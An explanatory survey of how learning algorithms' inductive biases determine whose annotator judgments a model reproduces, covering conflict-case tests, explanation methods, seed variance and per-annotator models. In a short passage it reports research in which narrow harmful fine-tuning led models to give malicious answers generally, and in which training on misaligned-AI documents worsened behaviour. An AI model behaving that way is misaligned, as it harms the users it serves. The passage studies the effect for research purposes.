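# Using model explanations and annotator data to describe a learning algorithm's inductive bias and values

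## What inductive bias, explanations and annotators have to do with one another

An inductive bias is a learning algorithm's tendency to return some rules rather than others that also fit the training data. Engineers usually care about it because it determines how a model handles inputs unlike those it was trained on. It also matters when the training examples carry human judgments that people dispute, such as whether a comment is sexist or a chatbot's answer is safe, because favoring one rule can then mean favoring the people who judge by it. To measure this kind of bias, researchers use the labels of individual annotators (the people, or sometimes models, who supply the judgments) and explanation methods, which describe what a model's outputs depend on.

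### Learning algorithms and the rules they return

A learning algorithm here means the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model. It includes the network's architecture, its starting weights, the optimiser, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and all the settings. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a function, possibly a random one, from sets of labelled examples to models. Training usually starts from random weights and runs through the examples in random order, so each run is one draw from a probability distribution over models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a second run on identical data may return a different model.

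An algorithm's inductive bias is therefore a property of that distribution, and a single trained model can represent it poorly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the final layers of a small pretrained language model to random values 80 times and trained every copy further on the same mixture of news text and exam questions. When the questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups. One group scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A single training run would have produced a model from only one of these groups, and the average score across all the copies is typical of neither group.

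A learning algorithm's inductive bias shows only when the data are underspecified, meaning that two or more rules fit them equally well. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. A model that uses shapes and a model that uses backgrounds will both label these photographs, and new ones of the same kind, correctly. Telling the models apart requires a conflict case, such as a bird in a street.

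In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), models read a string of parentheses and answer yes or no. Under an equal-count rule, the answer is yes when the string has as many closing marks as opening ones. A nesting rule also requires that the closing marks never outnumber the opening ones when reading from the left. There are sixteen strings of length four. Two of them, `(())` and `()()`, satisfy both rules, and ten satisfy neither. The other four, such as `())(`, have equal counts but bad nesting. If the training set held only the twelve strings on which the rules agree, both rules would fit it perfectly, and it would contain no evidence about which rule applies to the other four.

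There are other candidates besides these two. Sixteen strings can be labeled yes or no in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. Twelve labels rule out all but sixteen of those assignments. For any unseen string, eight of the remaining assignments label it yes and eight label it no, so a learner that weighted them equally would be tied between yes and no on every unseen string.

That tie is central to an argument the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made in 1980. Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances", as quoted by Gordon and desJardins. Without such a basis, a learner can only repeat the labels it has seen. More data shrink the set of unseen inputs, but the tie persists on those that remain. The guarantees of statistical learning theory also depend on such a basis, because they establish only that a method will come close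 to the best rule within a class that somebody fixed beforehand. Sterkenburg (2024) examines this dependence in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) restates the general conclusion that every learning method must have restrictive inductive biases.

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) distinguishes between bias as error, bias as unequal treatment and bias as departure from an ideal way of reasoning. Mitchell's argument shows that a learner must treat candidate rules unequally, but not that it must be inaccurate or unfair to any group of people. Whether this necessary bias amounts to a value is a separate dispute.

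Which rule a network learns depends on seemingly minor details of the algorithm. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a million longer strings that fit both rules. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On conflict cases, networks with one layer never followed the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers followed either, depending on settings and on the random seed. A few one-layer networks followed an unanticipated rule, answering yes if the string began with an opening mark. Weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting. A preference for the simplest rule could explain these results only if which rule is simplest changed with the number of layers.

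### Three families of explanation

Conflict cases help a researcher who already has two rules in mind. Researchers seldom start with candidate rules for judgments of offence or safety, but explanation methods can help find them.

The most common kind of explanation gives attribution scores, which are numbers for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the techniques. The simplest is to delete a word, or cover part of an image with a grey square, and measure how much the output changes. This misses words that matter only in combination. Shapley values, from game theory, account for combinations by adding a word to every possible subset of the other words and averaging the changes. A twenty-word comment has 524,288 such subsets for each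 word, so practical versions such as SHAP approximate the average. Gradient methods compute how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. LIME fits a small linear model to the behaviour around one input and uses its coefficients as the scores. Many of these methods approximate the same model locally but differ in which inputs they treat as nearby and how they measure error, which helps explain why two of them can disagree about a single prediction.

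A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that researchers fit to imitate the choices of an annotator or of a complex model. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) build one for each annotator. They first turn every text into a list of yes-or-no entries for named features, such as a mention of a weapon. Then they fit a weighted sum, or a short set of if-then rules, that predicts the annotator's label from that list alone. As a check, they instructed GPT-4o to label texts while treating weapons as safe, and again while treating drugs as safe. The surrogates recovered the difference from the labels. But a surrogate cannot find a feature missing from its list. If an annotator reacts to sarcasm and the list has no entry for it, the surrogate will put the weight on listed features that tend to accompany sarcasm.

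Training-data attribution traces a model's output, such as its score for one test comment, back to the training examples. An example's influence on that score is the score after training on the full dataset minus the score after training without that example. Retraining for every example takes too much compute, so influence functions estimate the difference from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained weights. Shah and colleagues instead use datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a model's output from which examples were in its training set. They fit these formulas to the outputs of many models trained on random subsets of the data.

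*MAGIC* (2025) points out a limitation of most such methods: they predict how a newly trained model would behave on average over the randomness of training, not how a particular trained model behaves. This is an advantage for studying inductive bias, because the predictions already describe the learning algorithm. Attribution scores and surrogates usually describe one model, so a claim about the algorithm requires repeating the analysis over many training runs.

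A convincing explanation of a model's output can be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects the process behind the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would trust the output when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked. Human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness, and a person able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

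Some datasets include rationales, the words an annotator marked as evidence for a label. If a model's highest attribution scores closely match those words, the explanation is plausible. The match shows that the model relied on the annotator's evidence only if the scores are faithful, which needs a separate test, such as deleting the high-scoring words to see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail.

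In the parentheses experiment, certain attention patterns (records of which symbols a network draws on) reliably predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule on conflict cases. But when Li and colleagues disabled the components that produced these patterns, they found that some of them had been suppressing that rule. Such a pattern can therefore be used to predict which rule an algorithm's models will follow, even though it is misleading about how they do it.

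### Why annotators disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the instructions may be unclear, or people may hold different values. Mistakes call for better training and quality control, unclear instructions for clearer wording, and different values for deliberation about whose view should count.

They looked for all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they were supposed to rate the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, which the instructions did not clearly cover. Millennials tended to call it unsafe when a chatbot answered a flat-Earth believer kindly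 and moved on to Mount Everest, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The researchers present this as a difference in values, but it also involves a change of subject, which they elsewhere attribute to unclear instructions. They concede that the boundary is blurry, and any clearer instruction about changing the subject would have to favour one view of whether it is acceptable.

It is also hard to tell whether an annotator's label reflects their values or a mistake. HateXplain contains 20,148 social-media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found disagreement on 48.7% of its training posts. For posts on which annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", they compared the words each annotator had marked as evidence. In 73.1% of the pairs with different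 labels, at least 30% of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. This overlap is hard to explain by misreading, but it is consistent with annotators having different thresholds for hate speech.

Annotators' thresholds for calling a post hateful rather than offensive may not be settled convictions. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. An annotator who is unsure whether a post is hateful or offensive could label it differently on a second reading, even while marking the same slur. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post cannot separate a real difference in threshold from noise. Repeated labels from the same person would help to tell them apart.

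Most datasets reduce annotators' judgments to a majority vote, which gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous judgment and drops the record of who dissented. A model that agrees with the dissenter is then counted as wrong. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) kept every label for 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, each judged for sexism by three native speakers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a set of smaller models trained on the data got fairly close scores against the majority label but made opposite kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed sexism that was implicit or that prescribed how women should behave. Annotator-level analysis, which keeps each person's labels separate, lets researchers ask whose judgments such errors favour.

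### Data, algorithm and explanation method

Suppose a classifier is trained on labels its annotators disagreed on, and it appears from its attribution scores to rely on slurs and ignore context, as one group of those annotators does. Attributing this to inductive bias requires first answering three questions separately.

If that group supplied most of the labels, almost any competent algorithm would learn to rely on slurs, so the finding would mainly reflect whom the researchers recruited.

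The clearest evidence of what the algorithm adds comes from training it on data that fit both groups' rules equally well, enough times to show which rule it tends to return. Correlations in ordinary datasets are weaker evidence. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that algorithms that predict each annotator's labels separately do better for people who agree more with the other annotators. The number of labels a person had contributed made no statistically significant difference. The link with agreement could be a bias towards popular opinions, as the paper interprets it, or it could arise because careless annotators agree less with everyone else and no algorithm could predict their random mistakes.

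The explanation method can also have a bias of its own. If it gives high scores to rare, striking words in any model, it would pick out the slurs even if the classifier had weighed the context throughout. One way to check for this is to apply the method to models whose rule the researcher already knows and see whether the scores change when the rule does.

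## Holding the data fixed to isolate the algorithm's preference

Suppose Ana labels a comment harmful if it contains a swear word, and Ben labels it harmful if it attacks a person. A researcher trains a classifier only on comments where the two agree, so each comment contains either both a swear word and an attack or neither. Both rules fit these labels perfectly. If the classifier then flags a comment that swears about the weather but not one that politely calls a colleague worthless, its preference for Ana's rule comes from the learning algorithm, including anything a pretrained network learned before it saw the comments.

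The researcher trains the model with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the examples, then changes one part of the algorithm, such as the architecture, and trains again on the same comments. If the models' behaviour changes by more than it varies between seeds, the changed part caused the difference.

### Scoring models against two annotators

The test set has 100 comments that swear without attacking anyone and 100 that attack someone without swearing. The models from five training runs flag, on average, 80 of the swear-only comments and 30 of the attack-only comments. Ana would flag all of the swear-only comments and none of the others, so the models agree with her on 80 + 70 = 150 of the 200, or 0.75. Ben would label all 200 the opposite way, so the models agree with him on 20 + 30 = 50, or 0.25.

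Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. For a model f and a rule h,

h-accuracy = (number of conflict cases x where f(x) = h(x)) / (number of conflict cases).

With two rules and yes-or-no labels, the two h-accuracies always add up to 1.

The score doesn't measure how many comments the models flag overall. If the models flag a share s of the swear-only comments and a share a of the attack-only comments, their agreement with Ana is 0.5 + (s − a)/2. Models that flagged every swear-only comment and half of the attack-only ones would also score 0.75, although they would flag 150 comments instead of 110. A score of 0.5 is even harder to interpret, because models can get it by flagging everything, flagging nothing, guessing, or giving both cues equal weight. So it helps to report both flagging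 rates and to check that the models are accurate on new comments where Ana and Ben agree.

The five runs scored 0.71, 0.78, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.71 against Ana. Their standard deviation is 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 0.70 to 0.80, so the algorithm leans towards Ana on these comments. But the interval covers only the randomness of training. The 200 test comments are also a sample, and a fresh 200 could shift the average by around 0.03, however many models the researcher trained.

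### GPT-3 and sixteen examples

Si and colleagues applied the measure to in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Here the learning algorithm is the language model plus the prompt format, and the examples are its training data. In January 2023 they tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002. Each prompt held sixteen examples, eight per label, that two rules fit equally well. For instance, the texts labelled 1 could all be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 all negative restaurant reviews. The models then labelled 1,200 conflict cases, such as positive restaurant reviews. The researchers averaged the scores over three random draws of the sixteen examples, so their error bars reflect variation in the data, not in how OpenAI trained the models.

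Davinci and text-davinci-002 both generally followed sentiment over rival cues such as a review's length or final punctuation mark. They differed on a task about whether one sentence implies another. The example labels matched both the implication and the type of text (government document or fiction). On test cases where these two cues conflicted, davinci followed the type of text 88% of the time and text-davinci-002 only 29%. Si and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. But its pretraining data also differed, so two parts of the algorithm changed at once and the comparison can't separate their effects.

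They also tried to push the models towards a chosen rule. Replacing eight of the 16 examples with conflict cases labelled by the type of text raised text-davinci-002's use of that cue from 29% to 66%. Keeping the original examples but renaming the labels to describe the type of text raised it to 95%, so a hint in the label names had more effect than direct evidence from eight examples. Neither approach worked well when the chosen rule was about word overlap between the sentences. The conflict cases raised the model's use of that rule only from 39% to 52%, and the new label names slightly lowered it.

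The experiment closest to the Ana and Ben example used online comments. One possible rule was toxicity, and the other was a feature such as which gender or religion a comment mentioned. Si and colleagues saw no clear preference between the two. This is some evidence that the models were not sorting comments by the group they mentioned, but guessing would also produce scores near 0.5, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions about bias towards protected groups. The experiment also used a single toxicity label per comment, so it could not show whose idea of toxicity a model followed. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so there is little reason to expect these percentages to hold for current models.

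### Changing one part of the algorithm

A cleaner comparison of architectures comes from Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*. They added an extra layer of pixels to small photographs, containing a pattern that gave away the label by itself. A fully connected network always used the pattern, which a simple linear rule can read. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, used the pattern or the photograph depending on the pattern's orientation. They sometimes chose the photograph even though this made them less accurate on test images. A general preference for simple rules would not produce that. (The comparison was not perfect, since the fully connected network trained for 60 passes through the data and the others for 40.)

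Comparisons of learning algorithms need to use the same training data because the data can also change the outcome. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models could solve a task either by memorising which tokens played which role or by learning the underlying rule. When the researchers reversed the roles at test time, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models trained with a larger vocabulary still answered well. An experimenter who changed the architecture and the vocabulary together would not know which had mattered.

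The part that changes can also be an earlier stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two language models on different synthetic documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed them to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on those same preferences. According to Anthropic's account, each model generalised to the value in its own documents. This is close to the case of Ana and Ben, except that the competing rules are explicitly values.

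It is less clear how long such an effect lasts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI. Its behaviour got worse in situations similar to the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, so a preference measured after one stage of training may not last through the next.

Another approach is to make an algorithm learn one rule under a constraint, then remove the constraint and see whether the rule survives further training. Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful examples can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, a result that experts failed to predict in a preregistered survey. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that a model can also learn to misbehave only on the narrow subject, but researchers needed an extra penalty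 to keep the misbehavior narrow. The related post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to misbehaving generally.

The general solution also had a lower loss on the training data, so two rules that give the same labels may not fit the data equally well. Ana's and Ben's rules both label every training comment correctly, but if swear words let a network reach those labels with more confidence, Ana's rule will have a lower loss. This still counts as the algorithm's preference because the loss is part of the algorithm, but changing the wording of the comments could remove it.

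### Probing pretrained models with many small tasks

The test described so far needs two candidate rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that needs only one, called an inductive bias probe. It measures whether a pretrained model relies on a given set of distinctions when it learns new tasks.

One of their examples is a walker on a line with five positions. The researchers pretrain a model on sequences of moves (left, right or stay). If the model keeps track of the walker, it should treat two sequences that end at the same position alike. To test this, they label each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune the model on 100 sequences with those labels. They record its predictions for new sequences, then go back to the pretrained model and repeat the process with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all. Two scores summarise the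 predictions:

R-IB = probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

D-IB = probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions

Here the state is the walker's position. Both scores are necessary, because a model that outputs 1 for every input has a perfect R-IB. The researchers rescale both so that a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both had predicted legal moves every time, so that measure did not reveal the difference. Results for the board game Othello were worse, relative to how well the models played. All five architectures predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time, but they often failed to separate different boards when learning a new task. They most often confused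 boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that they had learned to track legal moves more than the board itself.

The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. For the Othello transformer, increasing the data from 10 examples to 500 lowered R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. So it makes little sense to report a model's inductive bias without the size of the datasets used to measure it.

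Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning on gravitational forces it did not generalise according to Newton's law. Formulas fitted to its predictions differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In a small test, three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor force predictions. This test is much weaker evidence than the full probe because the researchers could not fine-tune these models, and instead gave each one ten known force values in the prompt without saying that the numbers were forces.

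In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) ran conflict-case tests on more recent models. They gave open-weight vision-language models images that combined two or three objects, or that showed an object with the name of a different one written over it. When the text and the object conflicted, people chose the object 67.5% of the time. Google's Gemma-4-12B did so 93.4% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%, while models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%.

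When told to attend to the text or to the object, the four models tested in detail did so at least 96% of the time. Examples in the prompt were much less reliable. After five examples meant to favour the upper of two images, the smaller Gemma-4-E4B chose it 4.6% of the time, down from 48.9%. These experiments show how finished models behave but do not isolate a cause in the algorithm, because the developers trained the models on different data and no one repeated the pretraining with new seeds.

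Measures of inductive bias can also be biased. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Akata, Voudouris and colleagues gave models such as Qwen-3 points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict more. The predictions looked most like those of a learner that expects rough curves. But when the researchers ran the same analysis on a statistical learner built to expect smooth curves, that learner also appeared to favour rough ones. A correction removed some of the language models' apparent preference for roughness. Further training on smooth curves shifted the models towards them, so the measure could detect a change in preference even where its absolute values were misleading.

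### A third annotator who fits the same scores

Another annotator, Cem, calls a comment harmful if its style is informal. In this dataset, the informal comments are exactly those with a swear word, so Cem agrees with Ana on all the training comments and all 200 test comments, and the models match him on 0.75 of the conflict cases too. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the algorithm favours swearing or informality as a cue, and training more models would not help. The difference matters to people who write casually but never swear, since a model that follows Cem would flag their comments.

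Swearing, attacks and informality can each be present or absent, which makes eight kinds of comment. The training set covers two of them (all three features, or none) and the test set covers another two. To compare Ana's rule with Cem's, the researcher needs comments of some of the remaining four kinds, such as a formal letter containing one swear word, or the text message "gonna be late lol". If the models flag the letter but not the text message, Ana's rule describes them better.

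There could always be a fourth annotator. The Othello result illustrates the problem. The models' low scores showed that they were not following the board, but finding something they did follow required testing a second candidate, legal moves. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test candidates that somebody specifies.

Teney and colleagues partly address this by training several models on the same data with a penalty that pushes each one to depend on different features. Three of these models, trained to answer questions about photographs, gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the images. Their experiments suggest that real image datasets often contain many more than two usable cues. Researchers can use such models to find rivals like Cem's rule before anyone interprets the scores. They can also use explanation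 methods or compare the training examples that two algorithms rely on. Models trained with the penalty cannot show which cue ordinary training would favour, because the penalty changes the algorithm.

### Why equally accurate models differ, and how many to train

Ana's scores varied only a little between seeds, but real differences can be much larger. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Developers usually select models by their accuracy on data like the training data. Many different settings of the weights can reach nearly the same accuracy, so which one training produces depends on incidental details such as the starting weights.

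D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. Growth of 0.2 per day could come from β = 0.6 and D = 2.5, or from β = 0.3 and D = 10. The epidemic peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D they started the fitting from.

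Neural networks behaved similarly. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. For each profession, the researchers then measured how much more similar each model rated a sentence about someone in that profession to a sentence about a woman than to one about a man. The correlation between these gaps and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, even though they differed only in their random seeds, so testing any one of them would have revealed little about the algorithm.

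Training only a few models with different seeds can miss rare outcomes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geography of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new examples of the same kind, the median accuracy was 0.89. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. A random sample of five of these models would have about a 76% chance of including none of those 15.

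Repeating only the fine-tuning would have hidden most of this variation. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models fourteen times each, the scores varied much less than they had between pretraining seeds, except for models near the borderline. Copying the internal representations of a good model into two poor ones raised their accuracy on mixed examples to about 0.28, but training them to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. So the relevant differences were inside the pretrained models, even where their outputs looked similar.

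Some kinds of model are more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared language models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. But models that make similar predictions on ordinary text may still behave differently on conflict cases. Fine-tuning can also be unstable on ordinary tests. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points across five seeds.

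The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. Five runs give a usable estimate of the average agreement with Ana when the scores are as close together as they are here. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between two algorithms with the same spread would take about a dozen runs of each. Supporting a claim that the algorithm always favours Ana would take far more runs. All five runs favoured her, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if 45% of all runs favoured Ben. An outcome as rare as Yang and Park's good models requires about 55 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

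The runs also have to repeat every stage that the claim covers. Twenty fine-tuning runs with different seeds from one pretrained model can support a claim about fine-tuning that model, but not about the whole procedure including pretraining. Almost nobody can afford to repeat pretraining for the largest language models, so most measurements of their preferences apply to one set of pretrained weights.

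## Measuring whose labels an algorithm reproduces

Ana and Ben each judged comments by a rule that fits in a sentence. Real annotators seldom follow such simple rules, so a researcher usually can't write conflict cases for them in advance. The researcher can instead compare a model's predictions with each annotator's labels separately to see whose judgments the model reproduces.

### An error score for each annotator

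To score a model against one annotator, take the test texts that the person rated, square the difference between prediction and rating on each, and average the results. Dividing by the squared range of the rating scale makes scores from different datasets comparable:

normalised squared error = average of (prediction − rating)² / (highest rating − lowest rating)²

If the task is yes-or-no and the model outputs a plain yes or no, this is the share of the person's labels that the model gets wrong.

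Suppose five people rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. Four of them give it 0 and the fifth gives it 4. A model with one output per comment minimises total squared error by predicting the mean, 0.8. Its normalised error is then 0.04 for each of the four and 0.64 for the fifth. The same prediction is optimal for every algorithm that gives one answer per text and minimises squared error, so the gap between these errors reveals little about how such algorithms differ.

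The gaps can also differ between groups of annotators. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, fine-tuned a language model to rate toxicity from 0 to 4, using 107,620 social-media comments with five raters each. Its predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average, but by 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators.

### Models that predict individual annotators

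One remedy is to let the prediction depend on which annotator's label is being predicted. Xu and Jurgens describe how methods have shifted from using everyone's labels to infer one hidden correct answer, to representing each annotator inside the model.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Most annotators label only a small part of a dataset, so the loss for each text covers only the heads of the annotators who labelled it. Every text still updates the shared encoder, so a head benefits from texts its annotator never read.

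They tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. The heads predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 63.2 (a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms). Eighteen separate models reached 60.9 and took seven times as long to train.

The heads did worse when annotators had contributed few labels. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set. Some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their heads had no positive examples of it. For two of the six emotions, a majority vote of all 82 heads beat an ordinary model trained on majority labels. Without those 29 annotators, the vote beat the ordinary model for four emotions, although the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

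Matrix factorisation is another way to handle sparse labels. It arranges the ratings in a mostly empty table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator, then gives every row and column a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the text's list by the annotator's list entry by entry and adds up the products. An entry in the text's list might track how crude the text is, and the matching entry in the annotator's list how much that person minds crudeness, although nobody specifies this beforehand. Neural collaborative filtering replaces this calculation with a small neural network.

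Plain matrix factorisation has no list of numbers for a text that nobody has rated. Gordon and colleagues solved this by using a language model to compute the list from the text's words. Their system also learns a list, called an embedding, for each annotator and each demographic group, and another network combines all three. It cut the average error from 0.90 points to 0.61. A version that used people's groups but not their identities reduced it only to 0.81, so most of the gain came from modelling differences between people within the same group. The full system also made the average errors for Asian and Black annotators almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.65.

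Gordon and colleagues nevertheless warn that such a system may lump similar people together and erase unusual perspectives. An embedding with few entries can represent only a few ways in which people differ, so the system assigns someone with a rare pattern of judgments the nearest common pattern.

Penalties on large values, which are common in these models, can have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives each annotator an offset from the average rating and adds λ times the squared offset to its loss. For a person whose n ratings are on average d points above everyone else's, the best offset is

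offset = n × d / (n + λ)

With λ = 10 and d = 2, the algorithm learns an offset of 1 from ten ratings and 1.8 from ninety. For a person with d = 0, the offset is right from the start. This is an inductive bias towards the consensus, because when the algorithm has little evidence about a person, it predicts that they rate as others do.

### Fifteen algorithms on 46 datasets

If many algorithms have this bias, they should make larger errors on people who disagree with others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone and colleagues (October 2026) looked for this in 46 English datasets, covering hate speech, offensiveness, politeness, humour and emotion. The 15 algorithms belonged to six families:

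- models with one head per annotator, built on five different text encoders
- two versions of a model that gives each annotator a small network of their own
- matrix factorisation
- neural collaborative filtering
- three uses of TabFM, a pretrained model that fills gaps in tables
- simple averages, which predict the mean of the whole dataset, of the text or of the annotator

They did not use large language models to predict the ratings, because early trials cost too much and brought no improvement.

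For each dataset, they held out 5% of the ratings for testing and used the rest to compute a disagreement score for every annotator. An annotator's score on a text is the share of the other annotators who rated it differently, and their overall score is the average over texts. Someone who differed from one of two other annotators on one text, none of four on another and all three on a third would score (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.5. All differences count equally, so on a scale from 0 to 100, the difference between 50 and 51 counts as much as the difference between 50 and 100.

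A regression then related each annotator's error to that score:

error = baseline for the dataset and algorithm + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × test count + remainder

Sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that the person did not rate. The logarithm of the test count corrects for people with few ratings being less likely to appear in the test set. All three variables are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's mean. Each pairing of dataset and algorithm has its own baseline, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset whose labels the same algorithm predicted.

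The estimate for β_D was 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.033. An annotator whose disagreement was one standard deviation above average therefore had a normalised squared error about 0.025 higher. On a yes-or-no task with yes-or-no predictions, that is two or three more wrong labels per hundred. On a scale from 0 to 100, it adds about 250 to the squared error.

The estimate for sparsity was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003, so errors were not clearly larger for people who had rated fewer texts. The researchers had expected larger errors for these people.

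They refitted the regression six times, leaving out one family of algorithms each time, and neither result changed much. They also resampled the 16 groups of related datasets 10,000 times. The link with disagreement remained, and the estimate for sparsity was again compatible with zero.

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that current algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. They suggest that people who withhold their ratings for privacy would probably not get worse predictions, and that dataset creators who want accurate models should work on guidelines that increase agreement. They acknowledge that the study is correlational and relies on the original datasets to represent what annotators really thought.

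The sparsity result supports the privacy advice less strongly than it appears to. In 20 of the 46 datasets, annotators contributed fewer than five ratings on average, so holding out 5% leaves most of them with no test rating and no error to analyse. The regression also has no term for the interaction between disagreement and sparsity. Under the offset formula above, extra ratings should help only annotators who differ from the consensus. If most annotators are close to the consensus, the average effect of extra ratings could be near zero even though dissenters need them.

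### Other explanations for the correlation

A pattern that all the algorithms share cannot distinguish one algorithm's inductive bias from another's. Leaving out each family in turn shows that no single family produced the result, but it does not give the size of the effect within each. Estimating a separate β_D for each algorithm would show how the effect differs between them. If, over enough training runs, one-head-per-annotator models had a coefficient of 0.01 and matrix factorisation had 0.04 on the same annotators, the difference would come from the algorithms. The researchers ran each algorithm only once per dataset, so this comparison would need more runs.

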